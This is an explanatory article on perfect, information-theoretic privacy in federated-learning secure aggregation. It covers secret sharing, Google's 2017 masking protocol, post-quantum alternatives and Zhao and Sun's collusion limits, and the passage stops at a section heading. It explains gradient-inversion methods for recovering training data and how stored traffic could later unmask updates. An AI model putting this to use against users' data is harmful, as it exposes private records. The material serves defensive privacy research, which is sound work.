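# Information-theoretic privacy in federated learning: what secret sharing guarantees against colluding users and the server

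## The training round, secret sharing and the meaning of perfect privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. In each training round, a central server sends the current model to the participants, called users or clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each user improves the model on its own data and sends back only the change, a vector of numbers called its model update. The server combines the updates into the next version of the model. Because each update depends on the user's data, a server that reads individual updates can sometimes infer the data from them.

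Secure aggregation protocols let the server learn the sum of the users' updates and nothing else about them. Some offer computational privacy, which lasts only while a certain mathematical problem is too hard for the adversary to solve. Others offer information-theoretic, or perfect, privacy, which means that, given the sum, what the adversary sees is statistically independent of the hidden updates, so computing power does not help. Perfect privacy holds against a coalition of up to T curious users who pool what they see with each other and with the server, where T is the collusion threshold. These protocols are built mainly with secret sharing, which splits a value into shares so that any T of them reveal nothing about it and a larger set recovers it.

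### One training iteration

At the start of an iteration, the server broadcasts the global model, a list of d numbers called weights. Each user copies it and runs one or more steps of gradient descent. In each step, the user computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as each weight changes, and shifts the weights to reduce the error. The user's update is the resulting model minus the one it received. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the global model and starts again. In the simplest variant, FedSGD, a user sends the gradient of a single batch of data. In the more common FedAvg, a user takes several local steps before sending its update.

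The server can sometimes recover a training example from the vector a user sends. Suppose the first layer of the network is fully connected, so that each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result on only if it is positive. For a single training example that activates the neuron, the gradient for the weights is the input multiplied by some number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the input. For example, if the input is (2, 5) and the number is 0.3, the server receives (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3, and the division gives (2, 5).

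With a batch of examples, the contributions add up, and the division works only at neurons that a single example activates. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) overcome this limit by recovering one example, subtracting its contribution from the gradient, looking for neurons that now have only one example left, and repeating, a process called peeling. From one FedSGD iteration, a server that only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images, with their labels, in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack needs that fully connected first layer.

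Other attacks are less successful. The best-known family guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this family on modern image classifiers and object detectors and judged reconstruction improbable even when the batch is a single image. They left out closed-form attacks like the division above, and attackers who already have a good statistical model of the users' data, so the two results do not contradict each other. The uncertainty has had practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local weights might expose patient information,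 and the providers did not extend the project. That model used tabular data, which Valadi and colleagues did not study. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records. A perfect guarantee for individual updates avoids this dispute because it does not depend on which attacks are known.

### From real numbers to a finite field

Updates are real numbers, which are awkward to hide. The natural method is to add a random number, called a mask. If the mask is uniform between −1000 and 1000 and the masked value is 1000.4, an observer knows that the update was at least 0.4. A wider range makes such leaks rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because no probability distribution on the real line stays the same when it is shifted, as Jaramillo-Velez, Rajput and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*.

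Protocols first convert updates to elements of a finite field, because adding a fixed element to a uniformly random one gives another uniformly random element. For a prime q, the field is the set of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, with addition and multiplication modulo q and division by any element except zero.

*LightSecAgg*, a secure aggregation protocol (So, He and colleagues, 2021), uses a typical conversion from real-valued updates to field elements. Each user multiplies the update by a whole number c, which sets the precision, and rounds the result up or down at random, with the nearer whole number more likely. With c = 10, an update of −0.37 becomes −3.7, which rounds to −4 with probability 0.7 and to −3 with probability 0.3. The rounded value is exactly −3.7 on average, so the errors tend to cancel across users and iterations. The user then adds the field size q to any negative result,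 so −4 becomes 97 when q = 101. After the summation, the server converts large elements back to negative numbers and divides by c.

The field has to be large enough to hold the sum of the updates, not just each update. In a field of 11 elements, 5 + 4 + 3 gives 1, and the server can't tell from the result that the total has wrapped around. If every entry of an update lies between −R and R, the sum of N converted updates lies between −NcR and NcR, so q must be at least 2NcR + 1. *CodedPrivateML* (2019), a framework for distributed training on hidden data, has the same condition for a single value, with c a power of two, and the same trade-off, in which finer rounding makes overflow more likely. The number of extra bits is modest. *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) gives it as log₂ N per weight, rounded up, so a thousand users who send 8-bit weights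 need 18 bits per weight.

Training can fail if the field is too small. Jaramillo-Velez and colleagues trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 5 users. Its accuracy was 86.5 per cent without secure aggregation and 85.7 per cent with a field of 2³¹ − 1 elements. With 2¹⁵ − 1 elements and coarser rounding, accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent, and with 30 users to 8.6 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. They propose using real numbers modulo 1, which form a circle and, unlike the full set of real numbers, have a uniform distribution. This method matched the unprotected accuracy whenever users divided their updates by a number at least as large as the number of users, which keeps the sum from wrapping round the circle. Without that division, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 users fell from 83.9 to 13.8 per cent. The method also needs every user to respond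 in every iteration, and a real computer can still represent only a finite set of points on the circle.

Protocols that multiply updates inside the field need a much larger field. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, score each update by multiplying it with a reference vector, which in the simplest case requires q to be at least 2Ndc³ + 1. For 100 users, a million weights and c = 1024, that is a 58-bit field. Only summing the updates, with entries between −1 and 1, would need 18 bits.

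### Entropy and the one-time pad

Entropy measures how uncertain a value is. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy H is the sum of −p log p over all of them. A number that is equally likely to be any of 11 elements has an entropy of log₂ 11, about 3.46 bits, and a number one already knows has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, after one learns Y. Mutual information is the drop from the first to the second:

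I(X ; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, that is, when learning Y changes none of the odds about X.

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defined perfect secrecy to mean that, after intercepting the encrypted message, the enemy assigns each possible message the same probability as before. The simplest system that achieves this is the one-time pad, which adds a uniformly random key to the message modulo n and uses each key only once. If the update is 3 in the field of 11 elements and the key, or mask, is 6, the observer sees 9. An update of 0 with a mask of 9 would also have given 9, as would an update of 1 with a mask of 8. Each of the 11 possible updates gives 9 with exactly one mask, and all masks were equally likely, so the observer learns nothing about the update from seeing 9.

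Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a mask must be at least as long as the update it hides. Reusing a mask breaks the secrecy, because subtracting the two masked updates reveals the difference between the original updates. Each user therefore needs a fresh random mask with as many field elements as the update in every training iteration.

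The pad hides each user's update in federated learning, but the server must still remove the total of the masks from the total of the masked updates without learning any single mask. Pairs of users can choose masks that cancel in the sum. The best-known protocol does this with masks derived from key agreement, whose secrecy depends on a hardness assumption. With secret sharing, the server can remove the total of the masks without such an assumption.

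### Shamir's scheme and ramp sharing

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, wanted a way to store a cryptographic key so that losing some copies would not destroy it and stealing a few would not expose it. His scheme rests on a fact from school algebra: two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general T + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree T. To share a secret s with threshold T, choose T random field elements as coefficients and form

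f(x) = s + r₁x + r₂x² + … + r_T x^T

User 1 receives f(1), user 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any T + 1 users can reconstruct the polynomial and compute the secret, f(0). For any T users, each possible value of the secret fits their shares with exactly one choice of coefficients. All choices were equally likely, so the shares reveal nothing about the secret, by the same argument as for the one-time pad. The field needs more than N elements because each user needs a distinct nonzero point.

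If every user adds its share of one secret to its share of another, the results are shares of the two secrets' sum, because adding two polynomials adds their constant terms. Secure aggregation by secret sharing depends on this property.

The weakness of threshold secret sharing is the size of the shares. *Discrepancy for Random Linear Codes* (2026) notes that in any threshold scheme, where T shares reveal nothing and T + 1 reveal everything, each share must be at least as long as the secret. A user who shares its update with 99 others in this way must send at least 99 times the length of the update.

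Ramp sharing shortens the shares by leaving a gap between the number of shares that reveal nothing and the number needed to recover the secret. It cuts the secret vector into m pieces, each 1/m as long, and puts them into one polynomial along with T random pieces. Each share is then 1/m as long as the secret. Any T shares still reveal nothing, but recovery takes m + T. LightSecAgg, by So and colleagues, uses this form with m = U − T, where U is the minimum number of users who must respond, so any U shares suffice. Xia and colleagues also use it, under the name threshold sharing, storing the pieces as the polynomial's values at agreed points and not as its coefficients.

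In a ramp-based protocol with collusion threshold T, a coalition of T + 1 may already learn something about the secret, even if it is below the reconstruction threshold. Suppose the pieces 3 and 5 are shared using f(x) = 3 + 5x + 4x² over the field of 11 elements, where 4 is the random coefficient. The first two shares are f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 7. Either share alone is uniformly random, but the two holders can together eliminate the random coefficient and learn that three times the first piece plus twice the second equals 8, which cuts the 121 possible pairs to 11. *SEC* (2026), a paper on short shares, warns that the definition requires no protection for sets between the privacy and reconstruction thresholds, and that some such sets may even reconstruct the secret. *Strongly secure ramp secret sharing schemes for general access structures* examines schemes in which a set of shares too small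 for full recovery can reveal part of the secret outright.

### Three users in a field of eleven elements

Let N = 3 and T = 1, and let users 1, 2 and 3 hold the single-number updates 3, 5 and 2. Each user draws one random coefficient and forms a line through its update. It gives each other user the line's value at that user's point and keeps the value at its own point. All arithmetic is modulo 11.

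| Line | Share of user 1 (x = 1) | Share of user 2 (x = 2) | Share of user 3 (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1: 3 + 4x | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| User 2: 5 + 7x | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| User 3: 2 + 9x | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Each user adds up its column and sends the total to the server. The totals 8, 6 and 4 lie on the line 10 + 9x, and any two of them are enough to find it. From 8 and 6, the line falls by 2 at each step, so its value at x = 0 is 10. Using 8 and 4 gives the same value. The server has the sum, 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, and would have had it even if one user had stopped responding after handing out its shares.

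If the server colludes with user 2, the coalition knows user 2's line, 5 + 7x, the two shares that user 2 received (0 from user 1 and 9 from user 3), and the line 10 + 9x. Subtracting user 2's line from 10 + 9x leaves 5 + 2x, the sum of the other two users' lines, so the updates of users 1 and 3 add to 5.

The coalition learns nothing more about the two updates than their sum. Suppose user 1's update was a. User 1's line passes through 0 at x = 2, so its coefficient must be 5a. User 3's update must then be 5 − a and its coefficient 2 − 5a, and this line passes through 9 at x = 2 for every a. If a = 1, the lines are 1 + 5x and 4 + 8x. If a = 3, they are the true ones. Every value of a fits what the coalition has seen in exactly one way, and all coefficients were equally likely, so the coalition is left with the same odds as if it had only been told that the two updates add to 5. If it already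 knows that updates are never negative and that the total did not wrap round, it can rule out a pair such as 10 and 6, but that deduction uses only the sum and prior knowledge.

Two colluding users can break the protection. Users 2 and 3 hold the values 0 and 4 of user 1's line, so they can work out that it rises by 4 at each step and starts at 3.

The example also requires a lot of communication. Each user sends two shares to the others and one total to the server, and each of these is as long as a full update. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, observe that when schemes use only random numbers that each user draws for itself, and users exchange messages during aggregation, total communication typically grows with the square of the number of users.

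### The guarantee as a formula

For the general case, let X stand for the updates of the honest users outside the coalition, V for everything the coalition sees, A for the aggregate and C for the coalition's own data. The guarantee is

I(X ; V | A, C) = 0

for every coalition of the server and at most T users. The vertical bar means "given": someone who already knows A and C learns nothing more about X from V.

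X contains all the honest users' updates, so the condition hides them jointly, which is stronger than hiding each one separately. If two updates share a one-time mask, for example, each is perfectly hidden, but subtracting one masked update from the other reveals the difference between the originals. V must include everything the server and the colluding users see. Yi and colleagues count every masked update that reaches the server, the random keys that the colluding users generated and the keys that others sent them. Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, include messages from users the server has already treated as dropouts, since a message that seems lost may only be late. Zhao and Sun condition on the colluding users' keys, while Yi and colleagues include those keys in V. The two conditions are equivalent because the keys are independent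 of the updates.

The terms after the conditioning bar define what a protocol may leak. In the example, if the updates are uniformly random, the coalition starts with 6.92 bits of uncertainty about the two honest updates, and the sum A removes half of that. The formula still gives zero because A is in the condition and the shares remove no further uncertainty. A protocol that also revealed the distance between each pair of updates could satisfy an equation of the same form, with the distances listed next to A, but it would be much weaker. Xia and colleagues condition on the colluding users' updates and datasets, the server's own update and small dataset, the current global model, and an aggregate that is a weighted average rather than a plain sum.

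Leaving the aggregate out of the condition causes the opposite problem. Jaramillo-Velez and colleagues state, without any conditioning, that the mutual information between one user's update and all the masked updates is zero. That cannot be right as written, because the server computes the sum from the masked updates, and a sum generally carries some information about each of its terms. The claim holds if the mutual information is conditioned on the sum.

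The guarantee of zero leakage also depends on assumptions that the formula doesn't state. The parties are assumed to be honest-but-curious, meaning they follow the protocol and then try to infer what they can. Yi and colleagues also assume private channels between every two users and between each user and the server, and suggest public-key encryption as one practical way to get them. With encryption, privacy again depends on a hardness assumption, at least against anyone who can record the traffic, which includes the server if the users' messages pass through it. Both Yi and colleagues and Zhao and Sun assume that updates are uniformly random and independent of one another, which real gradients are not. This is less worrying because both papers need the assumption only to prove that no protocol can be more efficient, and their protocols are private without it.

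The formula places no constraint on the protocol when T = N − 1. A coalition of the server and all users but one can subtract its own updates from the sum to get the last user's update, which is 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 in the example. Since A and C already determine X, the mutual information is zero whatever V contains, and even a protocol that sent every update in the clear would satisfy the formula. Zhao and Sun therefore consider only T ≤ N − 2, where at least two users are honest and the coalition learns only the total of their updates.

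## Google's 2017 protocol: privacy that rests on a hardness assumption

The best-known secure aggregation protocol does not meet this condition when the coalition includes the server. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed it at Google for mobile phones, which generally can't connect to one another directly, drop out without warning and often pay for the data they send. They wanted a protected update to use at most twice the traffic of an unprotected one. If every pair among a thousand phones exchanged a fresh random mask as long as the update, the traffic would exceed that limit hundreds of times over. The users therefore exchange short secrets, expand them into masks, and apply secret sharing only to the short secrets.

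### Pairwise masks from short seeds

Suppose every pair of users agrees on a random mask, a vector the same length as an update. The lower-numbered user adds the mask to its update and the higher-numbered user subtracts it. When the server sums the masked updates, the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates remains. If the masks are truly random, the privacy is perfect, because the masked updates are distributed exactly like random vectors with the same sum.

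To avoid sending long vectors, each pair of users agrees on a short random string, called the seed. Both users expand it with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose long output no feasible computation can distinguish from random numbers.

The pair obtains its seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which uses a publicly known group and an element g of it. One user picks a secret exponent a and publishes gᵃ, and the other picks b and publishes gᵇ. Each raises the other's public key to their own secret exponent, so both compute gᵃᵇ, which they hash into a seed. For example, with g = 5 and arithmetic modulo 23, the secrets 6 and 15 give the public keys 8 and 19, and both users compute 2. Anyone can find the exponents by trial in a group this small, so the protocol uses a large one. It relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell the hashed gᵃᵇ from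 a random string, given only gᵃ and gᵇ. Each user needs to publish only one public key to derive a seed with every other user.

### Recovery after dropouts

If a user drops out after the others have derived their seeds with it, its masks no longer cancel. The server could ask the remaining users for those seeds, but one of them might drop out before answering, and each new dropout would require another recovery round. Each user therefore splits its secret exponent into Shamir shares at the start and gives one to every other user. Any U shares recover the exponent and U − 1 reveal nothing, so the collusion threshold T is U − 1. As long as U users respond at the end, the server can rebuild a missing user's exponent and recompute its masks.

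If the missing user's update was only delayed, the server now holds both the masked update and the means to unmask it. This danger led Zhao and Sun to count late messages as part of what the server sees. To prevent it, Bonawitz and colleagues add a second mask, which each user expands from its own seed and shares in the same way. At the end, the remaining users send shares of the exponent for each user that dropped out, and shares of the self-mask seed for each user whose update arrived. An honest user never releases both kinds of share for the same user.

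The three users from the earlier example, with updates 3, 5 and 2, can run this protocol modulo 11. Single numbers stand in for the generator's long outputs.

| | Update | Self-mask | Pairwise masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 2 | +4 (with user 2), +9 (with user 3) | 7 |
| User 2 | 5 | 7 | −4 (with user 1), +6 (with user 3) | 3 |
| User 3 | 2 | 10 | −9 (with user 1), −6 (with user 2) | 8 |

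If all three masked inputs arrive, their total is 7 + 3 + 8 = 7 modulo 11. The server rebuilds the three self-masks, which add to 8, and subtracts them to get the correct sum, 10.

If user 3's message does not arrive, the server has 7 + 3 = 10. It subtracts the self-masks 2 and 7, which leaves 1. It then rebuilds user 3's exponent, recomputes the masks 9 and 6, and subtracts them, which gives 8, the sum of 3 and 5. If user 3's message arrives late, the server can add 9 and 6 to it, but the result is 1, which is user 3's update plus a self-mask that the server doesn't know. Without the self-mask, the result would be 2, user 3's update.

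A dishonest server could exploit the recovery step by telling half of the users that user 3 dropped out and the other half that user 3's update arrived, and so collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz and colleagues guard against this with a version that adds one round. The users sign the list of survivors that the server sent them, and each user releases its shares only after checking at least U signatures on the same list. This version also needs an outside party to vouch for the users' signing keys.

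### The cost of protection

With 1,024 users and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, each user transfers 1.73 times as much data as without protection. With 16,384 users and about 17 million entries, the figure is 1.98. Most of the increase comes from the extra bits needed to hold the sum, not from the secrecy. A sum of 1,024 updates needs 26 bits per entry instead of 16, which is already a factor of 1.63. In both configurations, keys and shares add about another tenth of the unprotected size, or roughly 215 bytes per other user.

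Computation is the heavier burden. Each user expands a seed into a full-length mask for every other user. The server's work grows with dN² in the worst case, because it must recompute the masks between users who dropped out and users who remained.

### Which parts are unconditional

Bonawitz and colleagues prove two privacy guarantees for honest-but-curious parties. Users who collude without the server learn nothing about the others' updates, even with unlimited computing power, because nothing they receive during the protocol depends on those updates. In federated learning they later receive the new global model, which does depend on the sum of the updates. The guarantee is weaker when the server colludes with fewer than U users. In that case, no efficient algorithm can distinguish what the coalition sees from a simulation that uses only the coalition's own updates and the sum of the others.

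The proof of the second statement replaces the real messages with dummy ones, one kind at a time, and depends on the coalition not noticing any replacement. Replacing the coalition's shares of a secret with shares of zero leaves the probabilities of what the coalition sees exactly the same, by Shamir's argument, and so does replacing an update plus a truly random mask with a random vector. The other replacements go unnoticed only while a computational problem stays hard. They replace the Diffie–Hellman keys and seeds with random strings, the encrypted shares with encryptions of zero, and the generator's output with truly random vectors.

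The public keys determine every pairwise seed, so the conditional entropy of the seeds given the public keys is zero. Only the computing time needed to derive the seeds keeps the server from learning them.

Delivering the seeds by hand would not restore perfect privacy, because the masks would still contain too little randomness. Shannon's theorem requires at least as many random bits as the message has bits. A user among 1,024 holds 1,023 pairwise seeds of 256 bits each, or about 262,000 random bits, to hide an update of 27 million bits.

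### What stored traffic could reveal

An honest-but-curious server may keep everything it receives. In this protocol, that includes the users' encrypted shares, which the server relays because phones can't reach each other directly. After a run, it has every user's public keys, a ciphertext of every share, the masked updates, and the self-masks it rebuilt to compute the sum. If a user's update arrived on time, only the pairwise masks still hide it from the server.

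| What fails later | What the server can compute from its records |
|---|---|
| Key agreement | A user's secret exponent from its public key, then all of its pairwise masks, then its update |
| Encryption of the relayed shares | Any U shares of a user's exponent, and with them the same update; also the self-masks of users that dropped out |
| Pseudorandom generator | Depends on the flaw; each update sits under the combined output of N − 1 unknown seeds, so a slight bias might give only statistical hints |
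| Secret sharing | Nothing, because its secrecy does not depend on computing power |

In the example, the server holds 7 from user 1 and already knows the self-mask 2. If it finds user 1's exponent, it can compute the pairwise masks 4 and 9 and recover the update, 7 − 2 − 4 − 9 = 3 modulo 11. Breaking one key exposes one user's update from one iteration. Users draw new keys for each run, so the attacker must break another key for each further update, but it can choose which users and iterations to target.

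The shares hide the shared secrets unconditionally only from someone who holds fewer than U of them. The server stores all of them in encrypted form, so this protection also fails if the encryption or the key agreement behind it is broken.

Security agencies call this threat "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in a press release of 2 December 2026 that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt once they can (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The delay gives little protection to updates computed from medical records, which stay sensitive for decades.

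### The private-channel assumption

Protocols with perfect privacy face the same threat unless the users have links that the server can't read. In the secret-sharing example of the previous section, user 1 sends the shares 0 and 4 to the other two users, and anyone who reads both can work out user 1's update. Yi and colleagues mention public-key encryption and quantum key distribution as ways to build such links, but quantum key distribution needs special hardware, so public-key encryption is the usual choice in practice.

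If the server can observe the ciphertexts, they belong to V in the formula for perfect privacy. Together with the public keys, they determine the shares, so the mutual information is no longer zero, however carefully the users drew their randomness. If the server never observes the ciphertexts, the guarantee against the coalition still holds, although an outsider who recorded them could decrypt them later.

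Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, are unusually open about this. In their system, devices send intermediate servers one-bit votes on whether each weight should go up or down, and the servers report the majority to a central cloud. Each pair of intermediate servers shares fresh one-time pads that hide the reports from the cloud. Joo and colleagues claim information-theoretic privacy only if the pads are truly random and the servers established them where the cloud could not observe, for example on random tapes distributed in advance. If the servers expand the pads from seeds, or exchange them over ordinary encrypted channels that the cloud can observe, the guarantee is computational.

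Yi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own scheme. It offers perfect privacy over private channels, but only computational privacy when Diffie–Hellman replaces those channels. That version needs fewer pairwise masks than Google's protocol.

### Post-quantum replacements

A large quantum computer would break Diffie–Hellman, so designers have been moving secure aggregation to problems that they believe resist quantum attack. Two earlier protocols, OPA and Willow, rely on lattice problems. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (Bitzer, Egger and colleagues, 2026) uses error-correcting codes instead, to provide an alternative in case someone finds better attacks on lattices.

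User j encrypts its update mⱼ as

yⱼ = sⱼA + eⱼ + C(mⱼ)

where sⱼ is a secret key, A is a public random matrix, eⱼ is a vector of random errors that is mostly zeros, and C(mⱼ) is the update written in an error-correcting code. Without the errors, anyone could look for the key by linear algebra. With them, the task becomes the learning-parity-with-noise problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, classical or quantum.

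Because the scheme is additive, the sum of the ciphertexts encrypts the sum of the updates under the sum of the keys. To decrypt it, the server needs only the sum of the keys, which a committee of users delivers by secret sharing. The server then subtracts the keys' contribution, and the error-correcting code removes the accumulated errors.

The errors are the main source of this scheme's overhead. The share of corrupted positions grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, so the code needs more redundancy. Decryption also reveals the sum of the errors to the server, which leaks some information about each user's own errors. Bitzer and colleagues prove that the scheme is still secure, but only as secure as the standard problem with an error rate of about p²/(q − 1), far below the scheme's own rate of p. They also found an attack showing that this loss is unavoidable when all but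 two users collude.

Rarer errors require longer keys. By their formula, 128-bit security with errors in 1 per cent of positions requires a key of about 870,000 elements in the smallest field and more in larger ones. The method therefore suits very long updates, where its relative overhead shrinks towards zero.

For moderate to high collusion thresholds, Bitzer and colleagues' protocol needs less communication than SwiftAgg+, which secret-shares the updates themselves with perfect privacy. Most of the reduction comes from secret-sharing keys instead, because their length grows more slowly than that of the updates. The users set up their keys once and reuse them with a new matrix in each iteration, so the same users must take part throughout, which is realistic for a group of hospitals but not for phones. The shares still travel through the server in encrypted form, and Bitzer and colleagues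 propose protecting them with HQC, a code-based method for transporting keys.

### What AI systems found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with an AI model. One effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. This has no direct bearing on the secrecy of aggregation because HAWK is not a key exchange. Signatures prove who sent a message but do not hide its contents. Google's protocol for honest-but-curious parties has no signatures, and the version for dishonest servers needs them only during a run, so a later forgery would not unmask any stored update.

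The other attack is on versions of AES, the most widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires. AES matters more here because the prototype of Bonawitz and colleagues used it both as the generator and to encrypt the shares, but the attack does not work on the full cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see it recover keys, while a claimed speed-up like the AES one is harder to verify.

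On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum key-exchange standard, ML-KEM. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the findings are theoretical and do not threaten current systems.

Two days later the NSA and two other US offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers.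 The companies did not name any algorithm. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

As of 5 December nobody had published an attack on key agreement, though there is circumstantial evidence that one exists. The NSA gave organisations a list of algorithms to look for in their systems, which covers elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this list that the 256-bit curves, which most Diffie–Hellman key exchange on the internet uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack needs no quantum computer.

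Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, so an omission does not show that an algorithm is insecure. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports two more hints. Security researcher Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken, though cryptographers can call a scheme broken long before an attack is practical. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. NIST has not named any algorithm.

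If Valsorda is right, secure aggregation is directly affected, because Bonawitz and colleagues ran their prototype's key agreement on P-256. Switching to another key exchange would protect future iterations but not traffic a server has already stored.

### Whether computational privacy is good enough

The practical case for the 2017 design is still strong. It handles thousands of phones, even when some drop out, with less than twice the traffic of sending updates unprotected. Perfect privacy would need much more traffic, and it would still depend on encryption if the phones could reach each other only through the server. An attacker who breaks the key exchange must also have stored the traffic and must then reconstruct data from an individual update, which works well against some models and poorly against others.

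Designers can also change the hardness assumption. Valsorda recommends moving key exchange to ML-KEM combined with an elliptic curve, so that an attacker has to break both. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is optimistic about the timing. He argues that if AI systems are going to become good at breaking cryptography, it is best for this to happen now, while the world is choosing new algorithms, because the problems that survive their attacks will deserve more confidence.

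Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. The events of December also weaken the argument that long study makes a hardness assumption trustworthy. Cryptographers had studied elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman for decades without breaking it, and if the rumours about P-256 are true, they missed a flaw that was there from the start.

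Perfect privacy against the server is practical for a small, fixed group of institutions. Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a million 16-bit weights. The sum needs 20 bits per weight, so each pair of hospitals uses 2.5 megabytes of random mask per iteration, or 2.5 gigabytes in a thousand iterations, which a courier could deliver on a memory stick. The server could never read the masked updates it records, but if even one hospital failed to respond, its masks would remain in the sum.

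## Zhao and Sun's two-round protocol: how many colluding users can be tolerated

The ten hospitals that use a memory stick of masks have perfect privacy only while all ten respond. Zhao and Sun worked out what perfect privacy requires when some users may drop out and nobody knows in advance which ones. They found the exact maximum number of colluding users that a protocol can tolerate and the least data that each user must send.

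### Why one round is not enough

Suppose each user sends a single message, and the server must be able to compute the sum for whichever users respond. A user can't know who else will respond, so its message has to work for every possible group. If only users 1 and 2 respond, their two messages must give the sum of their updates. If user 3 responds as well, the server still has those two messages and can compute that smaller sum too. With the updates 3, 5 and 2 from the earlier examples, the server gets the total, 10, and the sum of the first two, 8, and subtracts to find user 3's update, 2.

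If a one-round protocol tolerates even one dropout, a server that receives every user's message can compute the total without user 1, the total without user 2 and so on. Subtracting each of these from the full total gives it every user's update. Changing the encoding doesn't prevent this, because the server only uses the decoding that the protocol gave it. The users therefore have to send another message once they know who has responded.

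### Two rounds, with late messages counted

In Zhao and Sun's model, a trusted third party, which everyone assumes to be honest, gives each user random values before training. In the first round, each user sends the server a message computed from its update and its random values. The server waits for messages from at least U users, treats the others as dropouts, and sends each survivor the list of survivors. In the second round, each survivor sends another message, which can depend on the list. More users may drop out in this round, but at least U respond.

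The server must then recover the exact sum of the updates from everyone on the list, including users who dropped out after the first round. With four users and U = 2, for example, user 2 might drop out in the first round and user 3 in the second. The server must then recover the sum of updates 1, 3 and 4, although only users 1 and 4 responded in both rounds.

The privacy condition is the formula from the first section, I(X ; V | A, C) = 0. Here V contains the first-round messages of all N users and the second-round messages of all survivors, whether or not they arrived in time. C contains the colluding users' updates and all their random values, including those meant for survivor lists that did not occur. The condition must hold for every possible list and every coalition of the server and at most T users. If user 4 colludes in the example, the coalition may learn the sum of updates 1 and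 3, because it can subtract update 4 from the total. It may learn nothing more about those two updates and nothing about update 2, even if user 2's message arrives late.

### The limits

If U is at most T, no protocol can meet both requirements. If U is greater than T, each user must send at least one update-length in the first round (as many field elements as its update contains) and at least 1/(U − T) of an update-length in the second. Zhao and Sun also give a protocol that achieves both minimums at once. For 100 users, of whom at least 70 respond, and updates of a million elements, the second message has these minimum lengths:

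| Collusion threshold T | Second message, in update-lengths | Second message, in elements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/70 | 14,286 |
| 30 | 1/40 | 25,000 |
| 60 | 1/10 | 100,000 |
| 69 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 70 or more | impossible | impossible |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of users, so with the same U − T, a thousand users send no more each than a hundred. In Google's test with 1,024 users, a masked update takes up about 3.4 megabytes. With U − T = 100, perfect privacy would add a second message of about 34 kilobytes. The main overhead is the random values that users must receive before the iteration.

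The minimum depends on the worst case the designers planned for, not on how many users respond. If they set U = 70 and T = 60 and 95 users respond, each user still sends a tenth of an update-length, although a protocol designed for U = 95 would need only a thirty-fifth. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of existing schemes, which all fix the dropout threshold in advance.

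Setting U as low as the theorem permits, at T + 1, can also expose an honest user's update. The survivors may then be T colluding users and one honest user, and the coalition can subtract its own updates from the sum to get the honest one, as it can when T = N − 1. U must be at least T + 2 to guarantee at least two honest updates in every sum, which also keeps the second message to at most half the length of an update.

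### The protocol with three users

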